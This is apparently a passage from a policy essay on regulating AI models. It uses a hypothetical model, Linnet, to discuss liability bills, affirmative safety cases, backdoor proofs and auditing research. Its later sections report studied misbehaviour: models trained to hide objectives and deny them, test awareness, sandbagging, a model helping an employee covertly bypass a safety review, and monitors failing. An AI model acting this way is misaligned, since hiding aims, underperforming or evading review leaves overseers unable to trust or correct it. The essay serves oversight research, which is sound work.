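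The results therefore depended on the wording of the statutes and on whether the manufacturer could act on its own. Depp points out in *Certified Uncertain* that makers of generic drugs later escaped similar claims because federal law required them to copy the brand-name label. Linnet's developer resembles Wyeth, since it can change a hosted model's filters or warnings overnight. But if Congress created an AI certificate and copied the clause on medical devices, the developer's ability to fix the problem might not help an injured person.

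In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. According to the law firm Dechert, the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of a label bars state claims that the label should have carried a further warning. News From The States reports that the majority stressed that the agency had approved the label of the weedkiller Roundup and then re-approved it several times. Two justices dissented, warning that manufacturers may have less reason to seek a new label when new information about a risk emerges, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Similar protection for AI developers could leave them with little reason to tell the regulator about a problem, even though they are usually the first to learn of it.

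Depp opposes both government licensing of AI models and making compliance with a federal evaluation an automatic defence. He argues that a certificate would give established firms a marketing tool and legal protection at the expense of smaller rivals. He also cites a 2026 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, which found that medical-device firms launched fewer new products in years when they were defending liability suits. This supports the view that legal uncertainty discourages investment, although the effect was temporary and the suits also prompted firms to develop safer devices.

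### Bills to protect AI developers

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let the state's attorney general appoint private bodies to certify AI models. If a model was certified when it caused injury or property damage, its developer would have had a complete defence against claims for that harm, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

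New evidence could have ended this protection only for later injuries. A certifier had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met its requirements, and the attorney general could dismiss a certifier if new technology had made its methods obsolete. But the defence depended on the model's status at the time of the injury. If Linnet injured someone in August and lost its certificate after September's discovery, that person would still have had no claim.

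The committee objected that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for risks, and that businesses using their models would have a reason to avoid looking for them. It also expected competing certifiers to attract clients by lowering their standards. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which a claimant could rebut with evidence.

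SB 813 no longer included the presumption either when it became law in September 2026. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), sets up voluntary assessments by independent organisations, and the state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing them. An audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can therefore consider Linnet's January audit together with the September result.

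The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the U.S. Congress as the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, is narrower. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their products make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. Developers would have to publish a description of the model, its main instructions and its known limitations, and would lose their immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct.

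The Act also gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a "new and material failure mode." If it misses the deadline, it loses its immunity for later harm that the delay causes. If it publishes the problem on time, it can keep its immunity without repairing the model, unless leaving the model unrepaired is reckless. As under the EU Code, the period starts only when the developer learns of the problem. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025 and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

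SB 3444, an Illinois bill backed by OpenAI, would go furthest because it covers catastrophes. According to a WIRED report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms, such as at least $1 billion in property damage, if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements would also satisfy the bill's conditions, according to BillTrack50. A later discovery would remove the protection only if the developer responded to it recklessly.

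Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. The Illinois legislature instead passed SB 315 in May. SB 315 requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

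### Whether a threshold would be enough

Critics of finality reply that it suits reactors better than AI models, because reactors have decades of operating records. The backfit rule partly addresses this objection, because it protects owners from minor changes in the regulator's opinion but still lets the regulator act on serious discoveries. A similar rule could produce three different results for Linnet.

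| What September's method shows | Closest part of the backfit rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Linnet completes eight of the ten stages instead of seven, still within its approved limit | Ordinary test of benefit and cost | The approval stands unless a cheap safeguard would reduce the risk substantially |
| Linnet gets through the network, which its approval said it could not do | Compliance exception | The developer must correct the problem, with no need to show that the benefits justify the cost |
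| Linnet can disable many hospitals at once | Adequate protection | The regulator must act, immediately if necessary |

A threshold would also preserve most of the incentive to apply. If only one in ten of the new tests that would otherwise end a certificate meets the threshold, λ falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the certificate in the earlier example is worth $25 million, well above its $12 million cost.

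The result in the middle row depends on how the regulator words the approval. If the approval states that Linnet cannot break into a network, September's method shows that the statement was wrong. If it states only that Linnet failed January's test, the statement remains true, and the developer can argue, as Exelon did, that the regulator is changing its standard. Approvals should therefore describe the property that matters as well as the test result.

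The backfit rule also restricts the NRC more tightly when it orders changes to a plant than when it asks questions about one. NRC guidance describes a separate rule that requires owners to answer the agency's requests for information. An AI regulator could likewise run every promising new test on an approved model but require strong evidence before changing or withdrawing the approval. Customers would then have some assurance that the approval would last, and the regulator would still learn more about the model.

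The ordinary cost-benefit test is the hardest part to transfer. NRC staff can estimate how much a new pump would reduce the chance of damage to a reactor's core, but nobody can yet estimate with similar confidence how much a new filter would reduce the harm from Linnet. If the regulator has to prove a substantial gain, it may fail for lack of data, and a dangerous approval will stand. Once independent teams have reproduced a serious result, it would be better to shift the burden of proof to the developer, who would have to show why the approval should continue. This is reasonable for a hosted model, since adding a filter usually costs far less than rebuilding part of a reactor.

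## The case against resting approval on inspection

A regulator could make Linnet's developer justify the approval once independent teams have shown that Linnet can break into a network. Some critics of present practice would have demanded that justification in January, before anyone had found a fault, and kept Linnet off the market until the developer supplied it. Others accept that nobody may ever know everything Linnet can do, and would approve particular uses, chosen so that a mistake about the model does little damage.

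### Approval only after a positive case for safety

Under affirmative safety, the burden of proof is on the developer to show that a model's risks are low. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of harm. Its illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. A developer that could not show its model was below the limits could not build or release it.

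The developer would offer evidence about the model's outputs, internal workings and training. For the internal workings, the paper suggests a test with perhaps 100 models that behave identically on the chosen inputs. Some would have learned to disobey whenever nobody was watching, and the developer would have to identify them from their internals alone. Regulators would also look at the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

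Nobody can yet supply much of this. Wasil and colleagues knew of no interpretability finding that could meaningfully strengthen a positive argument for safety. Two years later, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a July conference, still listed probes that models learn to evade and tests run with a fraction of the computing power used in deployment. The numerical limits are also hard to verify. A limit of 1 in 100,000 requires about 460,000 trials without a failure, by the same arithmetic that gave 4.6 billion for the braking system, and testers can't run repeated trials in which civilisation is at stake. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the known failure rates of its pumps and valves, but a neural network has no comparable parts.

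In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart, who worked at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain why more testing would not close the gap. They treat any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and cite a model whose success rate at exploiting one type of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% when researchers changed the software around the model.

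They consider misuse the easier case. Testers only have to find whatever an attacker could find, which is possible in principle if they have better access than attackers and nobody steals the weights. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester brought out. Extra training can force a model to reveal a skill only where humans have examples to train it on. Testers can also tempt a model to misbehave when it seems to the model that nobody is watching, but if it resists, they still don't know how it will act elsewhere. A model that acts on its own could also do harm during training or inside the company, before anyone applies for approval to release it.

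Barnett and Thiergart admit that they have no adequate alternative. In the meantime, they recommend giving outside auditors the same access that developers have, and setting limits well below the level at which tests indicate danger. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), proposes halting development if a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its tests.

MIRI has argued for a global halt to frontier AI development since 2024. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. The halt could last decades. In June, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) described a halt as the only one of four scenarios studied that did not carry an unacceptable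 risk of catastrophe.

A halt on training does not settle what to do about models that already exist. The treaty would let people keep using current AI, so if Linnet's training finished before the treaty began, Linnet would stay in service and September's discovery would still need a response. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on training are not enough once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running.

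### What a mathematical proof covers

Certified robustness, the most common kind of proof for neural networks, guarantees that no change to an input below a certain size will alter the model's answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such certificates do not yet make a model secure, although they look like ideal evidence for a positive case because a proof does not depend on how hard the testers tried.

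In one popular method, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ a cautious (low) estimate of the most common answer's share, and p₂ a cautious (high) estimate of the runner-up's. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker moves the input by less than

r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If a system that reads road signs has σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then r is about 0.64.

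The guarantee does not cover whether the answer is right. If somebody doctored the picture before it reached the system, the certificate applies to the wrong answer. A system that gave the same answer to every picture could receive a certificate each time.

The guarantee also holds for only one measure of change, the straight-line distance r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so an attacker who changes each of them by 0.0017, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the picture outside the protected region. Each change is less than half the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use the certificates to guide their search, and that a company told its model is "guaranteed" may neglect other defences.

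A proof about Linnet would likewise establish only the property stated in the theorem, and nobody knows how to write "cannot break into a company's network" as a theorem that mathematicians could prove.

### Planted flaws that inspection cannot find

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant some flaws that no efficient inspection can find.

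An attacker with less control over training has less scope to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for triggering bad behaviour reaches the model only through the answers attached to doctored training examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, so can a defender who has full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. If the rule is too hard to learn, the model doesn't learn it either, and the attack fails. Experiments on four language models fitted this pattern.

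The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which are hard to get if nobody has seen it used. Kaneko's result also does not cover someone who controls the training process or writes the weights directly, a case the 2022 proof allows. It is therefore more reassuring to a developer worried about poisoned data than to a regulator worried about the developer.

A defender can sometimes remove a flaw without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. In the easiest case, the correct answer for the sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate answers, and inputs wrap round like the hours on a clock. Suppose the defender wants the answer for x but suspects that x is a trigger. The defender picks a random input s, asks the model about x + s and about s, and subtracts the second answer from the first.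 Each of these two inputs is random on its own, so neither is likely to be a trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time. If the defender does this nine times, with a new s each time, and takes the majority answer, the chance of an error falls below one in a million.

The defender can use this technique without seeing the weights, but needs to know what kind of pattern the correct answers follow. Nobody knows of such a pattern for writing software or managing a hospital's appointments, so the technique would not clean Linnet. It also would not remove Linnet's ability to break into networks, an ability that nobody planted.

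The 2022 proof depends on cryptographic assumptions, and in autumn 2026 AI models found new weaknesses in cryptography. On 30 November Anthropic released papers on lattice cryptography, whose security depends on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Part of the 2022 proof assumes that one such problem is hard. But Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no practical consequences for today's security systems. It also reports that a cryptographer at MIT said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", so an inspector with ordinary computers could not use it. A theoretical attack can still undermine a theorem, so mathematicians should check whether this one extends to the problem the proof relies on.

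The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) issued with OpenAI on 5 December did not name the affected algorithms, but the companies said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. Another part of the 2022 proof requires only that some secure digital signature scheme exists, so breaking one scheme would not refute it. Neither announcement therefore overturns the limit on inspection, but both count against treating a proof of safety as permanent. The companies said the newly found weaknesses had always existed, in systems that people had trusted for years.

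### Approving the conditions of use

A regulator who cannot be sure that Linnet is safe could still approve it for rescheduling hospital appointments, on a machine that can reach only the appointments database. A clerk would confirm any large change. The developer would start by supplying three hospitals, then expand to thirty if no problems appeared in the logs. September's discovery would matter much less, because Linnet would have no network to break into. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a duty to prove safety would encourage such phased releases.

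The benefit depends on how well the safeguards work when the verdict is wrong. Let w be the probability that the regulator has misjudged the model, and f the probability that the safeguards fail when it has. The chance of harm is wf. With invented values of 20% for w and 1% for f, it is 0.2%. But a model that is better at intrusion than its testers believed may also be better at getting around the safeguards. If f is actually 30%, the chance of harm is 6%.

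Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, argue in detail for approving uses instead of models. The fallacy, in their view, is treating an explanation of a model's internal mechanism as the decisive condition for using it. Patients accept surgeons without a theory of how a surgeon's brain works, because the profession has examinations, supervised practice, liability and a way to revoke licences. Ability also varies between similar tasks. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution.

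Understanding a model's internals doesn't guarantee control over it either. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well hazards could be detected in a model's internal representations and how well its output reflected them.

One proposal is for developers to publish a measure called Verification Coverage beside a model's capability scores. Despite its name, it records whether six safeguards exist for one particular use, not what share of the model's behaviour somebody has verified.

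| Component | What it asks | Example for Linnet at a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved purpose? | The share of logged requests that concern appointments |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | Clerks compare new schedules with clinic hours |
| Monitoring maturity | Would failures after release come to light? | A statistical plan for tracking missed appointments |
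| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named hospital manager |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A patient can have a person review a cancelled slot |
| Revocation readiness | What would end the use, and who decides? | A written error limit and someone who can switch Linnet off |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six,

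VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆),

so excellent monitoring cannot make up for the lack of an appeal. A score of 1 permits a regulator to consider the use but does not oblige it to approve. The rule would be demanding. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States had documents that included a prospective study for surveillance after sale.

The EU Code gives a developer "a reasonable amount of time" to reassess an unchanged model. Revocation readiness, Konrad and colleagues' measure, would also tighten this rule by having the approval name the decision-maker and record how quickly that person must act.

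A yes-or-no score does not distinguish thorough monitoring from monitoring that barely qualifies. The measure also works better for hospitals, lenders and employers than for criminals. When a model's weights are public, Konrad and colleagues place the duties on whoever builds it into an important service, but an intruder who downloads Linnet will ignore duties such as appointing an accountable manager. Konrad and colleagues also concede that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive aims, so their scheme still needs inspection for that purpose.

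### When the waiting would end

Waiting for better inspection has drawbacks, and its advocates have not agreed on what should end the wait. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, burden industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They suggest lifting it once alignment research has solved its problems reliably for years and experts agree that the methods work, but they leave the details "open to debate". *Taking control* (2023), an early proposal for affirmative safety, conceded that experts did not know how to demonstrate such safety.

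Resting approval on inspection also risks circularity. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a strict affirmative standard but doubts that anyone can produce a watertight case for a very advanced model before training it. If regulators forbid the training until the case is complete, developers may never get the evidence they need to complete it.

Advocates reply that delay makes control harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run at the treaty's limit would achieve as much in three years as a run 27 times larger does now, which is why the treaty restricts research too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a paper on how states may lose the option to govern AI as they delay.

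On a simple calculation, a year's halt is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than the harm from the halt divided by the harm from the catastrophe. For human extinction that ratio is tiny, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a halt would reduce the probability at all. During a halt, inspection might improve quickly because researchers would have time to catch up, or slowly because they would have no stronger models to study. In a June statement that MIRI quotes, Anthropic supported having the option to slow or pause, which is a much weaker position than supporting a halt.

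Regulators could set a more definite end point by agreeing to consider approvals once independent teams can reliably pick out the deceptive models in the test that Wasil and colleagues describe. But researchers would have trained those models to deceive, and an aim that arose by accident might look different inside a model.

### Safeguards are tested too

Approving the conditions of use still depends on fallible tests. Linnet's regulator has to believe that the filter stops attacks and that the monitor detects misuse, and later evidence can overturn those beliefs, as the safeguard failure alleged in June 2026 illustrates. Monitoring is especially vulnerable to this problem when a second model does it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes it as good news that developers can use models to monitor other models, because no very significant scheming or collusion has been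 seen. That observation is itself a judgment about safety that a better test could reverse.

*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, reports that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control typically expect them to break down eventually, once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out to them. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the essay predicts that different methods will fail at about the same time. Adding safeguards then helps less than it seems to. Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in a thousand cases if their failures are independent, but nearly once in ten if the same weakness defeats them all.

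Some safeguards depend much less on the model than others. If the hospital's machine has no network connection, it will stay disconnected whatever anyone later learns about Linnet. A read-only database account relies on ordinary software, which engineers can test without understanding Linnet, although a model skilled at intrusion might find a fault they missed. Refusal training and a second model's judgement depend on the kind of verdict that is most likely to be overturned. Regulators should therefore rely mainly on physical and access limits to prevent the worst harms, and count refusals and AI monitors as extra protection. These limits also rule out some valuable uses, since a security firm can't use Linnet to defend its network without connecting Linnet to it.

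## How far better tools change the verdict on the same model

Nobody appears to have published a survey that reinspects previously approved models with better tools and counts how many fail. Most of the evidence on how often better tools reverse approvals comes from auditing games, in which researchers plant a secret in a model and measure which tools find it. A smaller amount comes from later tests of released models with better methods.

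### Four teams and a planted objective

The best-known auditing game appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the hidden objective of pleasing its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. They first trained it on documents they had written about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

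Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could examine its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective. A regulator relying on the fourth team would have wrongly approved the model, and the other teams' methods would have exposed the mistake even though the model had not changed.

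Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the game cannot show which mattered more. The data clearly helped. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools succeeded in earlier games by leading auditors back to the planted documents. An inspector of a real model may have no such documents, because the relevant examples could be extremely rare or the aim might not come from any particular data.

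### Turning activations into sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build a natural language autoencoder from two altered copies of the model being inspected.

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activations at one point as a long list of numbers, h.
2. The verbalizer, a copy that accepts such a list as input, writes a short description of it, z.
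3. The reconstructor, a copy that keeps only the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to recover the original numbers. It never sees h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the recovered numbers closer to the originals.

The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss,

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output and the double bars denote distance. If L₀ is the loss from guessing the average activation every time, then 1 − L/L₀ measures how much of the variation the descriptions capture. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would be perfect.

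The idea is that a description must contain real information about the activations if the reconstructor can rebuild them from it. But the loss does not reward truth or even readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. To check whether the verbalizer was passing hidden codes to the reconstructor, they also tried paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. Either change reduced the score only slightly, so the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

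Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the model with the invented Oxford study, this time using an AI agent that had no access to the training data as the auditor. The agent identified the hidden objective in 12–15% of runs with the new tool and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found a description of the activations that mentioned known reward-model biases.

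The tool raised the success rate at least fourfold, but the auditor still failed about six times out of seven. The tool mainly helped the auditor connect the model's odd behaviours to a motive, and did not help it find significantly more of them. It would therefore help more in judging whether the model has a hidden aim than in judging whether it gives sound medical advice, which testers can check by asking medical questions.

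Some seemingly minor choices had large effects. When the researchers trained the tool on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model, instead of just before the middle, its descriptions no longer mentioned reward models, though they often mentioned particular biases. An inspector who chose the later layer could have missed the objective. Agents that could search the planted documents often found the answer almost immediately, which is a good reason to archive training records along with the weights.

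### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises the test. Some models write that they suspect they are being tested, but testers who read only the writing will miss suspicions that stay in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for these unwritten suspicions in Claude Opus 4.6. They sampled 50 points from each response, generated a description of the activations at each point, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation.

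The descriptions indicated that the model was aware of being tested in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions during coding, although it never mentioned this. The rate was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate.

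These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed anything. Sampling 100 points instead of 50 would probably raise them. The method also missed known cases in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer. It detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in writing, probably because 50 points covered so little of a long response.

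A verdict may still hold after 16% of the runs are discarded. If Linnet behaved well in 1,000 runs and recognised 160 of them as tests, 840 would remain. But those 840 may not be a fair sample, because a model might be most likely to recognise a test when the temptation is crude, and testers often care most about those scenes. The figures show that the old evidence is weaker than it appeared, which justifies running better tests. They don't yet justify reversing the verdict, because they don't show that the model would have behaved worse if it had been fooled.

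### Simpler methods often find more

New inspection methods can work without reading activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right.

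| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many conversations in which the model wrote the user's lines | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditors had supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

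In the three best arrangements, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent had to use the same three techniques by hand, it scored 34.5–35.0%, no better than with chat alone. Most of the gain therefore came from automating techniques that auditors already knew. A reopening trigger limited to new inventions could miss an old technique that has become effective. The finding also weakens the development risk defence.

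Tools that read or alter activations helped with some of the easier models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from descriptions and had received the milder training against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of the four training recipes best resembles a future model with a real hidden aim.

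An auditor can also miss a problem when a tool turns up relevant evidence. One tool picked out features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and never identified the cheating. A better auditor using the same tool might have reached a different verdict.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage for simple methods. They trained models to use a secret word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender while denying that they knew it. They uncovered the instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time by supplying the start of an answer, such as "My secret is:", or by getting the model to write the user's lines. Reading the models' activations also helped, but less.

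Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations, such as whether it is hiding a word, narrowed the gap. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool scored 59% on the encoded instruction, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability tool, and 21% against 4% on the secret word. It matched or beat the best text-only methods on two of the three secrets. Tools for reading activations have therefore improved, but unevenly, and an inspector returning to an old model should try new prompting methods as well.

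### What a clean audit is worth

A low detection rate limits how much anyone can learn from an audit that finds nothing. Let p be the probability that a model has a hidden aim before the audit, and d the chance that the audit finds the aim if there is one. With no false alarms, the probability after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The table uses an invented prior of 10%. Its last column shows how many of every hundred models with a clean audit would later fail under a tool that detects 90% of hidden aims, if that tool's misses were unrelated to the earlier audit's misses.

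| Detection rate of the first audit | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean result | Later reversals per 100 cleared models |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% | 8.8 |
| 15% | 8.6% | 7.8 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.0 |

The rates of 3% and 15% resemble those that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured without the training data. Those measurements come from one unusual model, and the agent knew there was something to find, so they can't serve as estimates for real audits. Still, when detection rates are this low, a large relative improvement in a tool may barely change the verdict. Raising the rate from 3% to 15% multiplies detection by five but reduces the remaining probability by only about one percentage point.

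The same arithmetic affects how a regulator should read its own record. If it retests a hundred models cleared at the 3% detection rate with a tool that detects 15%, it should expect only one or two reversals, although nine or ten of the models have hidden aims. The number is low because the tool is weak, but a defender of final approvals could cite it as evidence that approvals are reliable. To interpret the number of reversals, testers also need to know how often the new tool finds a problem they have planted.

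Repeating a weak audit could help. If each run independently had a 15% chance of success, at least one of 15 runs would find the aim 91% of the time. But an auditor who reads the wrong layer in one run will probably read it in the others too, so repetition would help less than this calculation suggests.

An inspection tool can also be worse at finding a model's secret if it was trained on that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained activation oracles on models that were hiding a particular word. In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the model hiding the word named it only 35% of the time, compared with 94% for an oracle trained on the original model, before anyone had planted a word, and 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words. Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracle, so the information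 was present in the oracle but missing from its answers.

Training a reading tool only on the suspect model may make the tool worse at finding the secret the inspector is looking for. This is another reason to keep intermediate checkpoints, since the inspector could train the tool on a copy from before the suspect behaviour appeared. The problem doesn't always arise, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built their autoencoder from the misaligned model itself and still found its objective.

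### When the new finding is the mistake

Better tools can also produce false accusations. In one example from Anthropic, the autoencoder's output described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in it. A reader can catch this error by checking the text, but has no such check for a claim about what the model was privately planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat as training continued. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring points were more likely to be true.

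Other tools have similar problems. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often admitted to misconduct they had not learned, and the agent spent time on false leads. Some errors also did not show in the game's scores, because an agent could make nine false accusations and one correct one and still succeed. A regulator could not withdraw an approval based on ten accusations when nine of them could be false.

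In December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared several models, some of which were sandbagging, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. A little extra training restored the sandbagging models' full ability, even when the second team had only one correct example to train on. But the training sometimes raised the scores of the other models too, so a jump in score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

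If a tool raises a false alarm on a fraction a of innocent models, the probability that an accused model is guilty is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)a).

If a model has a 10% prior probability of having a hidden aim, and a tool has a detection rate of 15% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a model it flags has only a 25% chance of having one. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1% raises that chance to 62.5%. Raising the detection rate to 90% while keeping false alarms at 5% raises it to about 67%. For a weak tool, reducing false alarms can therefore make a flag almost as reliable as detecting many more hidden aims would.

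If two different tools each detect 15% of flawed models and wrongly flag 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent, a flag from both would raise the probability that the model is flawed to 50%. A second team that repeats the first tool's measurement adds much less evidence, because it may repeat the tool's mistake. Regulators who ask for independent confirmation before ending an approval should therefore want a different method as well as a different team. Anthropic likewise tries to corroborate the autoencoder's output before fully trusting it.

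This problem affects capability findings less. If witnesses see Linnet get through a network, then it can get through that network, and the remaining doubt is whether the test was realistic or the testers helped too much.

### Released models with new scores

Evidence about capabilities comes from real models as well as altered ones. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from AISI, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated networks, one of which took 32 steps to break into fully. Raising the limit on how much text a model could process during an attempt from 10 million tokens (pieces of text) to 100 million improved results by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no special skill to obtain them.

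The weights were the same at both budget limits, so a verdict based on the smaller budget would have understated what the model could do. An improvement of 59% would take Linnet from seven of its ten stages to past the end of the test. A developer's two-stage safety margin under the EU Code would have been too small, even though the later tester had only spent more money. As computing gets cheaper, an approved model can exceed its safety margin in this way without any research breakthrough.

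Better tools don't always raise a model's score. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR used more tasks and different testing software to re-estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that various models could complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by about half and the estimate for a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by more than half, though neither model had changed. These revisions reflect better measurement more than better elicitation, but in either case a regulator with a fixed limit would have to decide whether to change its verdict. A lower score could justify allowing a model onto the market that the old score had kept off.

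Researchers have also found unexpected behaviour in released models by searching for it systematically. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real users. An AI investigator flagged strange responses, then edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review because its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold", and it refused when that line was removed. Each investigation cost about $1–2, so a regulator could afford thousands of them on every approved model.

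### Planted behaviour and natural behaviour

In an auditing game, researchers know the right answer because they trained the aim into the model themselves. But that training may leave traces that a naturally occurring aim would not. Brief training on one narrow subject can make that subject show up throughout a model's activations, even when the prompt is about something else, so a tool can succeed just by looking for whatever seems out of place.

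Cywiński and colleagues found this problem in their own work. In an early draft, the models learned their secrets from small sets of specialised examples, and tools that read activations were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. When the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated conversations, the advantage shrank. A tool may therefore look powerful in one game because of how the model was trained.

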